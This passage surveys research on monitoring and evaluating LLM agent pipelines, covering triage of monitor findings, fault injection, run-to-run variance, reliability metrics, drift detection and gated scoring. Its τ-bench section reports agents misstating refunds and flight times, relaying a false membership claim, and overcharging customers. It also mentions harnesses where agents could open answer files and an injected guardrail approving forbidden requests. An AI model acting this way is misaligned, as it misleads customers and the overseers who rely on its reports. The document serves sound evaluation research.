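A team that receives 10,453 findings has to decide which ones to read. Boston and colleagues adapt failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers in aerospace and car manufacturing use to list how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. Traditional FMEA ranks failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Their version is a process for grouping findings from a running system into classes, assessing the risk of each class, ranking the classes and choosing a response. Risk depends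 on severity, probability and exposure, which is how much of the system the failure affects and for how long.

The severity levels come from MIL-STD-882E, a system safety standard of the US Department of Defense. The examples in the last column apply them to the refund pipeline.

| Level | Effect | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Stop automated processing and escalate | Every customer receives two refunds |
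| L2, critical | Gives materially wrong results or misses something significant | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on it | A refund goes out without an identity check |
| L3, marginal | Gives degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling | The email doesn't mention when the money will arrive |
| L4, negligible | Has almost no effect | Automatic handling, or none for now | The email arrives a second late |

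The routing rules sent all 243 critical findings to people and left the 10,210 marginal ones to automated tracking. Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold reduction in the findings analysts have to review. The rules used only severity, and the researchers did not test probability or exposure because they consider both impossible to estimate meaningfully in a synthetic test of one system.

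The researchers had also assigned a severity level to each monitor before the experiment. Every within-run monitor had level L3, and the cross-run and structural monitors had L2. The conclusion that scope determines severity therefore restates a design decision rather than an experimental result, and no finding could reach L1 or L4. Because triage only looked up the level of the monitor that had fired, the same method in the shop would give a refund that is 50 cents too high the same priority as one that is $5,000 too high, if the same rule detected both.

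Of the 243 findings that went to people, 220 came from the manifest rule, and all 220 were about stray files. In a footnote, Boston and colleagues explain that their simulator counted hidden files that macOS creates alongside ordinary ones, so it declared 20 documents per run when there were only ten. The pipeline processed all ten. The rule correctly flagged the mismatch, but the fault was in the simulator. Boston and colleagues nevertheless present these findings in the abstract and conclusion as an integration gap in the pipeline.

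Without the manifest rule, the reduction would be even larger, from 10,233 findings to 23, according to the paper. But the reduction measures only how much less people have to read, not whether they read the right findings, and here they mostly did not. The hard-coded invoice schema was a real defect that affected every run, yet its findings had level L3, so the routing rules left all 10,057 of them to automated tracking. An analyst who followed the triage would have received 220 notices about stray files and none about the defect that the paper recommends repairing first.

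Including probability might have prevented this, because the runs showed the grounding rule's 100% firing rate. Grouping would also have helped, by showing the analyst each rule's repeated finding once, with a count. The 10,277 findings from the two rules would then shrink to two entries, both worth reading.

### Three stages of maturity

Boston and colleagues use the experiment to derive a model of how monitoring should change as a pipeline improves. In the first stage, system characterization, wiring defects dominate and the team uses monitoring to find which connections to repair. In the second stage, after those repairs, error detection becomes possible, and variation in the findings may reveal tasks on which the pipeline succeeds only sometimes. In the third stage, reliability tracking, the team follows how often failures occur, how long repairs take and how many repairs work.

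The experiment covers only the first stage. The paper presents the other two as predictions, which can be tested only by following a single system while its developers repair it. For the audit pipeline, it predicts that once the extraction stage uses the right schemas, grounding findings should fall from 45.7 per run to almost none, and the completeness monitor should become the main signal of task errors. The drop in grounding findings is very likely, because the wrong schema causes them. The prediction about completeness is doubtful, since a wrong quantity or date doesn't make an extraction less complete.

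The authors also acknowledge that their documents were synthetic, that the five error types come from a single audit procedure, and that they studied one system with two particular defects. They expect the division into scopes and the triage method to carry over to other multi-stage document pipelines, but not the firing rates, CVs or severity distributions. A team in another field would have to write its own monitors and set its own thresholds.

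The paper advises starting monitoring early. The grounding rule supports this advice, since a low-effort check exposed a serious defect without using the correct answers. The order of the stages has less support, because a monitor that doesn't use a broken stage's output can find task errors before that stage is repaired.

### Faults injected into working pipelines

Other researchers have deliberately damaged working pipelines, which gives them a comparison with healthy runs that the audit experiment lacked. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-source pipelines for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search finds relevant passages and a model uses them to answer a question. The study's fault injector altered the input or output of one stage during a run, so that later stages reacted as they would to a real fault. For example, it cut a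 search query in half or removed the passages that contained the answer.

Many of these injections had no effect. LLM judges that were not told where the researchers had intervened confirmed a fault at the targeted stage in only 345 of 634 runs. In the final test set of 480 runs, which favoured confirmed faults, all 210 injections into query rewriting and query encoding succeeded. Of the 150 aimed at the answering model, where the injector surrounded the right passage with misleading ones, only 33 succeeded. The final answer was wrong in 128 of the 322 runs with a confirmed fault. An evaluator who plants an error therefore has to verify that it changed the run before counting it as a monitor's miss. Boston and colleagues verified that their errors were in the documents, but the paper reports no such check on the traces.

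Other studies built this verification into their tools. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault on the affected span of the trace. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues compared every damaged run with a clean run on the same input and corrected their injector whenever the expected sign of the fault was missing.

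The RAG study also contradicts the link that Boston and colleagues draw between within-run monitoring and constant defects. Naveed and colleagues' system used only data from the run being checked, combining rules, text-similarity measures and questions to a small LLM. It flagged the right stage in 90% of the runs with a confirmed injected fault, although these faults varied from run to run. It also raised false alarms in 14% of the runs in which the LLM judges had found no fault. Both figures measure agreement with these judges, whose labels were also used to train the system.

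Zhang and colleagues came closer to a fair test of scope because they kept the faults and detectors the same and changed only the number of runs the detector was given. They injected ten types of fault into five agent systems and asked language models to name the fault from the trace. With one trace, the best model was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. The researchers then gave smaller models a clean run of the same task for comparison. This raised the rate at which a model with 14 billion parameters included the right fault in its top three guesses by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools.

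Comparison with a clean run didn't help with every fault. When the injector forced a guardrail to approve a forbidden request, the trace showed an approval, as did the clean run for a harmless request. Telling them apart requires knowing the policy. Adding a clean run also lowered recognition of corrupted tool outputs by 5 to 15 points, perhaps because agents' outputs vary in wording even without a fault. These results fit the earlier distinction between comparisons and rules.

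Language models also did poorly at some tasks that suit a simple rule. Every injected loop contained at least three identical tool calls, but the best model listed a loop among its top three guesses in only 12 of 25 cases. A rule that counts identical calls would flag all 25, though it might also flag harmless repetition. Zhang and colleagues left such a detector to future work.

The audit pipeline's cross-checking stage approved documents it had nothing to compare with, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a close parallel in messages between agents. The researchers disturbed these messages in 15,882 runs on web, programming and office tasks, and 80.2% of the runs failed. They call a failure silent if the run continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share was 76.2% when a message arrived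 with part of its content missing. None were silent when the message that should hand over the evidence never arrived. In one run, a verification agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the scoring counted the run as a failure because the evidence was incomplete, so the 80.2% includes some runs that a user would have considered successful.

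Two other projects found the same weakness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos, a tool that alters the responses agents receive from a model provider. They report that truncated and empty responses spread through a system silently, and that attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3% of the time. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations against twelve tool faults. On average, the agents passed about nine of ten tests when a tool failed to execute properly, but fewer than five of ten when it returned poor data. An explicit error gives an agent a reason to try again, while incomplete data looks like an ordinary result. Requiring a stage to return an error when a required input is empty makes the failure visible.

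The damage from a fault also depended on how the agents were connected. In two of the three arrangements that Zhou and colleagues tested, evidence had only one route to the agent that made the final decision, and about 3% of disturbed runs succeeded. The third arrangement added a direct connection from the agent that gathered the evidence, and 53% succeeded. Switching to this arrangement made 19% to 27% of failed runs succeed, compared with at most 4.5% for switching to a different model. The extra connection helped only if the fault occurred after the evidence existed. When the original request was lost, there was no evidence to send by either route.

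Checking only the outcome can also miss errors that a sound part of the system compensates for. In a smaller experiment by Zhou and colleagues, every disturbed run with the extra connection succeeded, yet in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A check on the evidence eliminated these errors without changing the success rate. In the audit experiment, by contrast, a broken stage kept the error from showing.

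How long a fault lasts also matters. The audit pipeline's defects were permanent, while many injection tests disturb a single call or message. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) distinguishes permanent, transient and intermittent faults. It modelled them on incidents from 1,774 code repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. In the AgentChaos experiments, persistent faults overrode the advantages of sturdier designs. But none of the three teams (Naveed et al., Zhou et al. and Zhang et al.) planted errors in a pipeline with a permanent defect and then repeated the test after a repair, so how much detection a team loses to masking is still unmeasured.

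## Repeated runs of the same task

A pipeline's success rate across many different requests reflects both that some requests are harder than others and that the pipeline may succeed on a request in one run and fail in another. Running each request several times separates these effects. It also shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed, which a team needs to know before crediting a new prompt with an improvement.

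### Why identical runs differ

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output.

In practice, repeated runs of the same task don't always produce the same output. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists rate limits, timeouts, retries, tool errors and loose scoring rules as sources of variation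 in the rest of the pipeline.

One different token can change a whole run, because the model bases each new token on the text it has already written. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents token by token. With DeepSWE-preview, two runs typically diverged at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run planned to "search for" a class and the other planned to "check" the source code. The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

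Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier either, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise in a test. If the shop tests its refund pipeline at one temperature and deploys it at another, the scores are for a different pipeline from the one it deploys.

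### pass@k and pass^k

Suppose agent A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, while agent B solves each task half of the time. Both average 50%, but they differ on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| pass@4 | 50% | 94% |
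| pass^4 | 50% | 6% |

For agent B, all four attempts succeed with probability 0.5⁴, or 6%, and all four fail equally often. The shop could use agent A and send the kinds of request it cannot handle to a clerk. Agent B can fail on any request, but retrying would help if the shop had a way to check that a result is correct before the payment goes out. Without such a check, a high pass@k is of little use, since the shop would not know which attempt to keep.

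To estimate these measures, a team runs a task n times and counts c successes. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs from n:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in six of ten runs has a pass^3 of 17%, because all three runs succeeded in 20 of the 120 possible sets of three. Its pass@3 is 97%, because at least one run succeeded in 116 of those sets.

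*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k, because this effectively draws runs with replacement and can count one lucky success several times. With a success rate of 60% and k = 3, this method gives 0.6³, or 22%. The error is large when there are few runs. If an agent succeeds half of the time, its true pass^5 is 3%, but the method gives 11% on average when applied to five runs.

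The calculation also has to be done separately for each task, and the results then averaged. Raising the overall average of 50% to the fourth power would give 6% for both agents, which is wrong for agent A.

Milletarì and Kundu used these measures to assess how extra training changed a Qwen model. They tested it on a benchmark of simulated business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with about 100 tasks in each of five areas. Average success in banking support rose from 48% to 62%. Across all areas, however, the gain was no longer statistically significant at pass@5, and the two versions scored almost the same at pass@20. Training seems mainly to have made the model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

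### How far scores move

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperature settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems scored by automated tests. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within each combination, the best and worst benchmark scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. A new agent that beats an old one by two points on a single run of each may therefore be no better.

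| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

DeepSWE-preview solved over half of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5), but fewer than a sixth in all five (pass^5), a gap of 37 points. The largest gap between pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@5 is 24.9 points, which the paper's introduction mistakenly gives as the largest gap between best and worst case.

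A score on 500 tasks also varies less between runs than most teams can expect of their own scores, because random successes and failures partly cancel out over so many tasks. With 50 tasks of the same kind, a standard deviation of 1.5 points would become 4.7. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports repeated evaluations of unchanged agents on five benchmarks. The standard deviations ranged from 4.5 on a customer service benchmark to 20.8 on PinchBench, but each was based on only four or five measurements.

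Newer models are not always more consistent across runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, Claude Fable 5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025, so the 0.001 difference between the two models was too small to show which was better.

An agent's average score can stay nearly constant across runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one coding agent whose overall quality index varied by less than one point out of 100. The agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Low variance may also mean only that the agent always fails. One configuration in *SWE-NFI* (2026), a benchmark of improvements to existing code, scored zero in all five runs.

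### Hard tasks and inconsistent agents

Researchers in psychology and medicine have long used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) to check whether a measurement is repeatable. Mustahsan and colleagues apply it to agents:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

Agent A has an ICC of 1, because all its variation comes from the difference between tasks. Agent B has an ICC of 0.

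Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question 64 times on two benchmarks, GAIA (whose questions require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning) and FRAMES (which requires facts from several documents). They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-4o with web search answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more accurate, and recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too.

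The paper's own figures, however, show that GPT-4o was more repeatable than GPT-5, because it nearly always failed. The variance within questions, which measures inconsistency directly, was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. The ICC was still higher for GPT-5 because the variance between questions grew much more, from 0.019 to 0.160. An agent that solves every task 95% of the time would have an ICC of 0 and fail the recommended test against agent A, although almost anyone would prefer it to A. The variance within tasks is a better number to report than the ICC, alongside the success rate.

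They also find that the ICC takes 8 to 16 runs per question to stabilize for the easier levels of GAIA and about 32 for the hardest. Some of these runs are avoidable, because their formula for the variance between tasks uses each task's average result, which still contains some random variation, and so overestimates the ICC when runs are few. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, subtract that random variation and recommend a pilot of only two or three runs per task.

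Their main question was whether to spend a budget on more runs or more tasks. If a benchmark is a sample from a larger population of tasks, then:

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / runs per task) / number of tasks

Extra runs of each task reduce only the error from variation between runs, while extra tasks also reduce the error from differences between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data in which an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 because the results come from only 20 tasks.

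Zhou, Wen and colleagues tested 16 models on 99 programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times each with two prompts. About 80% of problems either passed all five times or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%. These models were relatively predictable because they only had to write one program per problem, at a low temperature. Repetition helps more when agents are less predictable.

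If new tasks are expensive to prepare, it is worth running each one more than once. The best number of runs per task is √(w × t / (b × r)), where w and b are the variances within and between tasks, t is the cost of preparing a task and r is the cost of a run. Suppose writing the correct answer to a test request takes $10 of a clerk's time and a run costs 10 cents. If w/b is 0.28, as in the LeetCode study, the shop should run each request about five times. If the two variances were equal, it should run each about ten times.

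### Consistency, robustness and predictability

Repeated runs can vary in more than whether they succeed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure several other things that can vary. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 validation tasks of GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from the customer service benchmark τ-bench (leaving out 24 with errors). Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

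Consistency has three parts. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an even split scores 0. With five runs, one run that differs from the rest lowers the task's score to 0.36. The measure slightly overestimates consistency in small samples. For example, agent B would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true value is 0.

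Trajectory consistency compares the actions in each pair of runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs. The other compares their order, by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an agent looks up the order, checks identity and pays in one run, but checks identity first in another. The runs score 1 on frequency because they use the same actions, and 0.33 on order because two of the three steps differ. Resource consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the coefficient of variation averaged over measures such as cost and time.

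To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues disturbed the runs in three ways: they made tools and interfaces fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data and the names in the tools, and gave five paraphrases of every instruction. They then divided the new success rate by the original one and capped the ratio at 1. To measure predictability, they asked each agent afterwards how confident it was and compared its answer with the result. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but excludes safety so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset a rare but severe violation.

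In one study, agents' reliability rose only slightly over 24 months while their accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Most coped well with failing tools, but many had more trouble with paraphrased instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

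Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest are Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the last two were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. It is unknown whether this finding holds for later models such as Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.

Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but reliability had little room to rise. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 on robustness, because it has few successes to lose, and 0.80 on outcome consistency, because it nearly always fails. The most reliable agent scores 0.94 and 0.83. About three quarters of the difference between the two agents' overall reliability scores comes from predictability. Pass^5 is more informative about whether agents have become more dependable, because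 it gives no credit for consistent failure.

The dashboard's measure of predictability is how often an agent was more confident in a task it solved than in one it failed, where guessing would score 0.5. The agents score from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate one scores 0.54. If the refund shop sent only that agent's low-confidence refunds to a clerk, it would catch few of the agent's mistakes.

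Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. They agree that this would be redundant for an agent that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that, and that of two equally accurate agents, one may fail on a fixed set of tasks and the other at random. Agents A and B are an example. Another objection is that consistency is not always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that varies its route may get round obstacles better. The researchers reply that users can leave out any measures that do not suit their application. That is reasonable, but it means that the overall score is not comparable across applications. They also acknowledge that they used one harness per benchmark, and that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they are in use.

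### How many runs are enough

If a fault occurs independently in each run with probability p, the probability that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Share of runs with the fault | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 67% |
| 10% | 29 | 41% |
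| 5% | 59 | 23% |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.5% |

If the shop sees no failures in 59 runs, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%, but not that it is below 1%. The runs must also include requests that can trigger the fault, and the shop must be able to recognize it.

Software can produce misleading confidence intervals when there are few runs. The bootstrap, a common method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, gives an interval of 100% to 100% after 20 successes in 20 runs, because there are no failures to resample. The Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, gives 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals from 15 pass-or-fail results contained the true value 96% of the time with Wilson's formula and 69% of the time with the bootstrap.

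Confirming a small improvement takes far more runs than finding a common fault. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs about 15.7 × s²/d² runs of the benchmark, where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the improvement. Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a two-point improvement needs 9 runs and a one-point improvement needs 36. With 500 tasks per run, 9 runs are 4,500 attempts per version. A set of 50 similar requests would take about as many attempts, because its score is noisier and the shop would have to repeat it nearly 90 times. Even then, the result would apply only to those 50 requests.

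Comparing two versions on the same requests can show that a difference is significant when the totals alone would not. Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 requests correctly and the new one 920. This difference would not be significant if each version had received different requests. If both received the same ones, McNemar's test uses only the requests that exactly one version got right. The test statistic is (|x − y| − 1)² / (x + y), where x counts the requests that only the new version got right and y those that only the old version did. The difference is significant if the statistic exceeds 3.84. It is 6.0 when x is 40 and y is 20, but only 2.6 when x is 80 and y is 60, although the totals are the same in both cases. Jarmak adds that both versions must face the same task, including the same tools, time limits and state of the files. She also advises deciding, before seeing any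 results, what the smallest improvement worth deploying is.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) considered a team with only one task. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs than between the averages of the six combinations. A comparison based on three runs of each would have favoured the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time, and telling the agents apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A few runs can still be useful for getting a better program, since picking the best rule-abiding program from three attempts beat a single attempt by a clear margin.

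### Testing after a change

Regression tests check whether a new version has become worse. Ordinary software tests expect the same output every time, so a pipeline whose output varies will sometimes pass and sometimes fail them even when its code hasn't changed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends testing properties that should hold in every run, or relations between runs. For example, an agent that handles refunds must never refund more than the price paid, and changing the customer's name must not change the amount.

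*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for requirements that a pipeline meets only some of the time. This prevents a team from reading "no significant difference" after ten runs as proof that nothing broke. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a ten-point drop with 90% probability takes about 100 runs per scenario. That figure fits a drop from a known success rate of 90%. If the team also has to estimate the old rate, it needs over 200 runs of each version.

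A sequential test can stop sooner. After each run, it compares how likely the results so far would be under two success rates, for example 80% (a regression) and 90% (no change). The ratio of these likelihoods starts at 1, doubles with each failure (0.2/0.1) and is multiplied by 0.89 with each success (0.8/0.9). With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop, the test stops and reports a regression when the ratio reaches 18, or a pass when it falls to 0.105. Five failures in a row would trigger an alarm, and 20 successes in a row would give a pass. In Bhardwaj's experiments with five models and three scenarios, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

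Bhardwaj also condenses each trace into a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and output structure, and tests whether the fingerprints have shifted. This detected 86% of changes in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. However, the test would flag both a version that skips the identity check and one that skips a redundant lookup, so someone has to look at what changed and decide whether it is a regression.

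### Detecting drift

A pipeline can also change without a release, because model providers update models without renaming them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who repeated a test of ChatGPT-5 after two months, using the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

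Kaplan proposes calibrating the test for drift. The tester first compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, answers from the same version differed on 2.8% and 7.0% of questions. The tester then applies changes of known size to see which ones the test detects. A report of "no drift" can then state how large a change the test could have missed.

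Kaplan made such changes by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice that contained a rising share of subtly harmful answers. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasons before it answers, and its answers showed no drift until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, it drifted steadily as the share grew. If the shop turns reasoning off in one stage to save money, it should test that stage with reasoning off. A single score over all questions would also have missed the drift, because it was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour.

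Cheaper methods check only whether the model behind an API has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending a one-token prompt and recording the probabilities of the one-token reply, which is enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Many providers don't return these probabilities, but the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the reply. It looks for prompts that produce different outputs when repeated, because a tiny change in the model then alters how often each output appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of this kind. Neither method shows whether a change is harmful, so they are best used to decide when to run the more expensive regression tests.

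There is less evidence that agents drift by themselves over long use. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, but the figure comes from a simulation, not real agents.

### What repetition leaves hidden

Repeated runs can show that a task always fails, but not why, even when the correct answers are known. While revising their study, Rabanser and colleagues audited their harness for ways to cheat and found that it had failed on every GAIA task with an Excel file because the code lacked an import. Five attempts at such a task give five failures and an outcome consistency of 1, as they would if the task were too hard for the model. The audit also showed that the agents could open a file containing the correct answers, which in repeated runs could only have appeared as consistent success.

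## Successful runs examined a second time

Most agent benchmarks score a run by its end result. Customer service benchmarks usually compare the final database with the correct one, so a pipeline that refunds the right amount without checking the customer's identity counts as a success. Several groups of researchers have re-examined successful runs. Some checked how the agent reached the result, and others asked professionals whether they would accept it.

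### Four consistency checks and a gate

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), of the travel technology company Amadeus, propose Procedure-Aware Evaluation (PAE). The evaluator first sorts the agent's actions into three kinds. Reading retrieves information, such as an order record. Writing changes something outside the conversation, for example by making a payment. Communicating sends the user a message. An ordinary check of tool calls covers reading and writing but ignores messages, so it misses an agent that refunds $48 and tells the customer it refunded $60.

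The evaluator then compares the actions with the policy, the tool results, and each other. The table applies the four consistency checks to refund runs that all pay the correct $48.

| Check | What the evaluator compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the policy | The pipeline pays without calling the identity-check tool |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with the policy itself | The email mentions a 14-day limit on refunds that isn't in the policy file |
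| Execution consistency | What the agent says it did with what it did | The email promises that a new kettle is on its way, but no stage ordered one |
| Data faithfulness | Facts in messages with the tools' results | The email gives the refund as $60 |

Each check covers the whole run and gives 1 if no step contains a violation and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues add two checks of how well the agent served the user. Intent adherence fails, for example, if the customer asked for contact by email only and the pipeline books a phone call. Question fulfilment fails if the customer asked whether to send the broken kettle back and got no answer.

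To get the final score, the evaluator multiplies the benchmark's own verdict by all six results:

gated success = success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

Since every factor is 0 or 1, a run with even one violation no longer counts as a success. Cao and colleagues call this gating, and they call a run with the right end state and at least one violation a "corrupt success". Adding checks makes a gate harder to pass. If a pipeline passes each of six independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all six in only 74% of runs.

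### Results on τ-bench

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts.

| Tasks | Model | Success | Gated success | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
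| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Between 27% and 78% of successes involved a violation, and the chance of four clean successes in four attempts fell to between 2% and 24%. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by seven points before gating and trailed it by eleven afterwards, while the airline ranking stayed the same. GPT-5 achieved at least one clean success on 87% of the retail tasks, so it can usually follow the rules but doesn't do so every time.

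GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which may have improved its score. But Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge flagged and confirmed 124 of the flags. They report no similar check of the successes that the judge passed, so the true number of violations could be higher.

The confirmed cases vary a lot in seriousness. In one, a customer falsely said that she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human agent with a note calling her a Gold member. The run got full marks because GPT-5 had looked up the record and left the database unchanged, although the note could easily have led the human agent to grant compensation she wasn't entitled to. In another, a customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral-Large-3 charged $209. At the mild end, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a customer that basic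 economy tickets can't be modified and left out an exception for cabin upgrades. All three runs score zero under the gate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest weighting violations by risk.

Many of the violations are better described as wrong results than as wrong procedures. The paper lists 178 violations in these airline runs, and 95 of them are false or unsupported statements about the policy or the data. For example, Kimi-K2-Thinking told a traveller that a flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m. The booking was correct, but the traveller also needed the right time. An outcome check that covered the agent's messages as well as the database would have caught this error without looking at the order of its steps. Another 50 violations are policy breaches, and finding those requires the trace.

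The second look also exposed faults in τ-bench itself. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled or changed. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered her a new flight for $186, which the policy permits. The model playing the customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 had no turn left to book the flight. The run counted as a success because the database was unchanged. With one more turn, GPT-5 would have booked the flight and scored zero, because the expected end state allowed only for a refusal. The booking would still have met the task's written criteria, which forbid only cancelling or changing the original ticket.

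Other airline tasks may have similar problems. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 tasks because of errors, but Cao and colleagues, judging by the counts in their paper, used all 50.

### Rules taken from the agent's own instructions

Someone has to supply the rules for a procedural check. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract them from the agent's instructions. The model may extract only rules that the instructions state explicitly. For an airline agent it found 68 rules about output, such as a ban on subjective comments, and 36 about the order and combination of steps. It also predicts which tool calls the task should need. LLM judges then score the trace from 0 to 100 on each set of rules, and AgentPex combines the scores:

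total = the lower of (lowest score on a critical set, weighted average of all sets)

This is a softer version of a gate. A poor score on a critical set limits the total but doesn't reduce it to zero.

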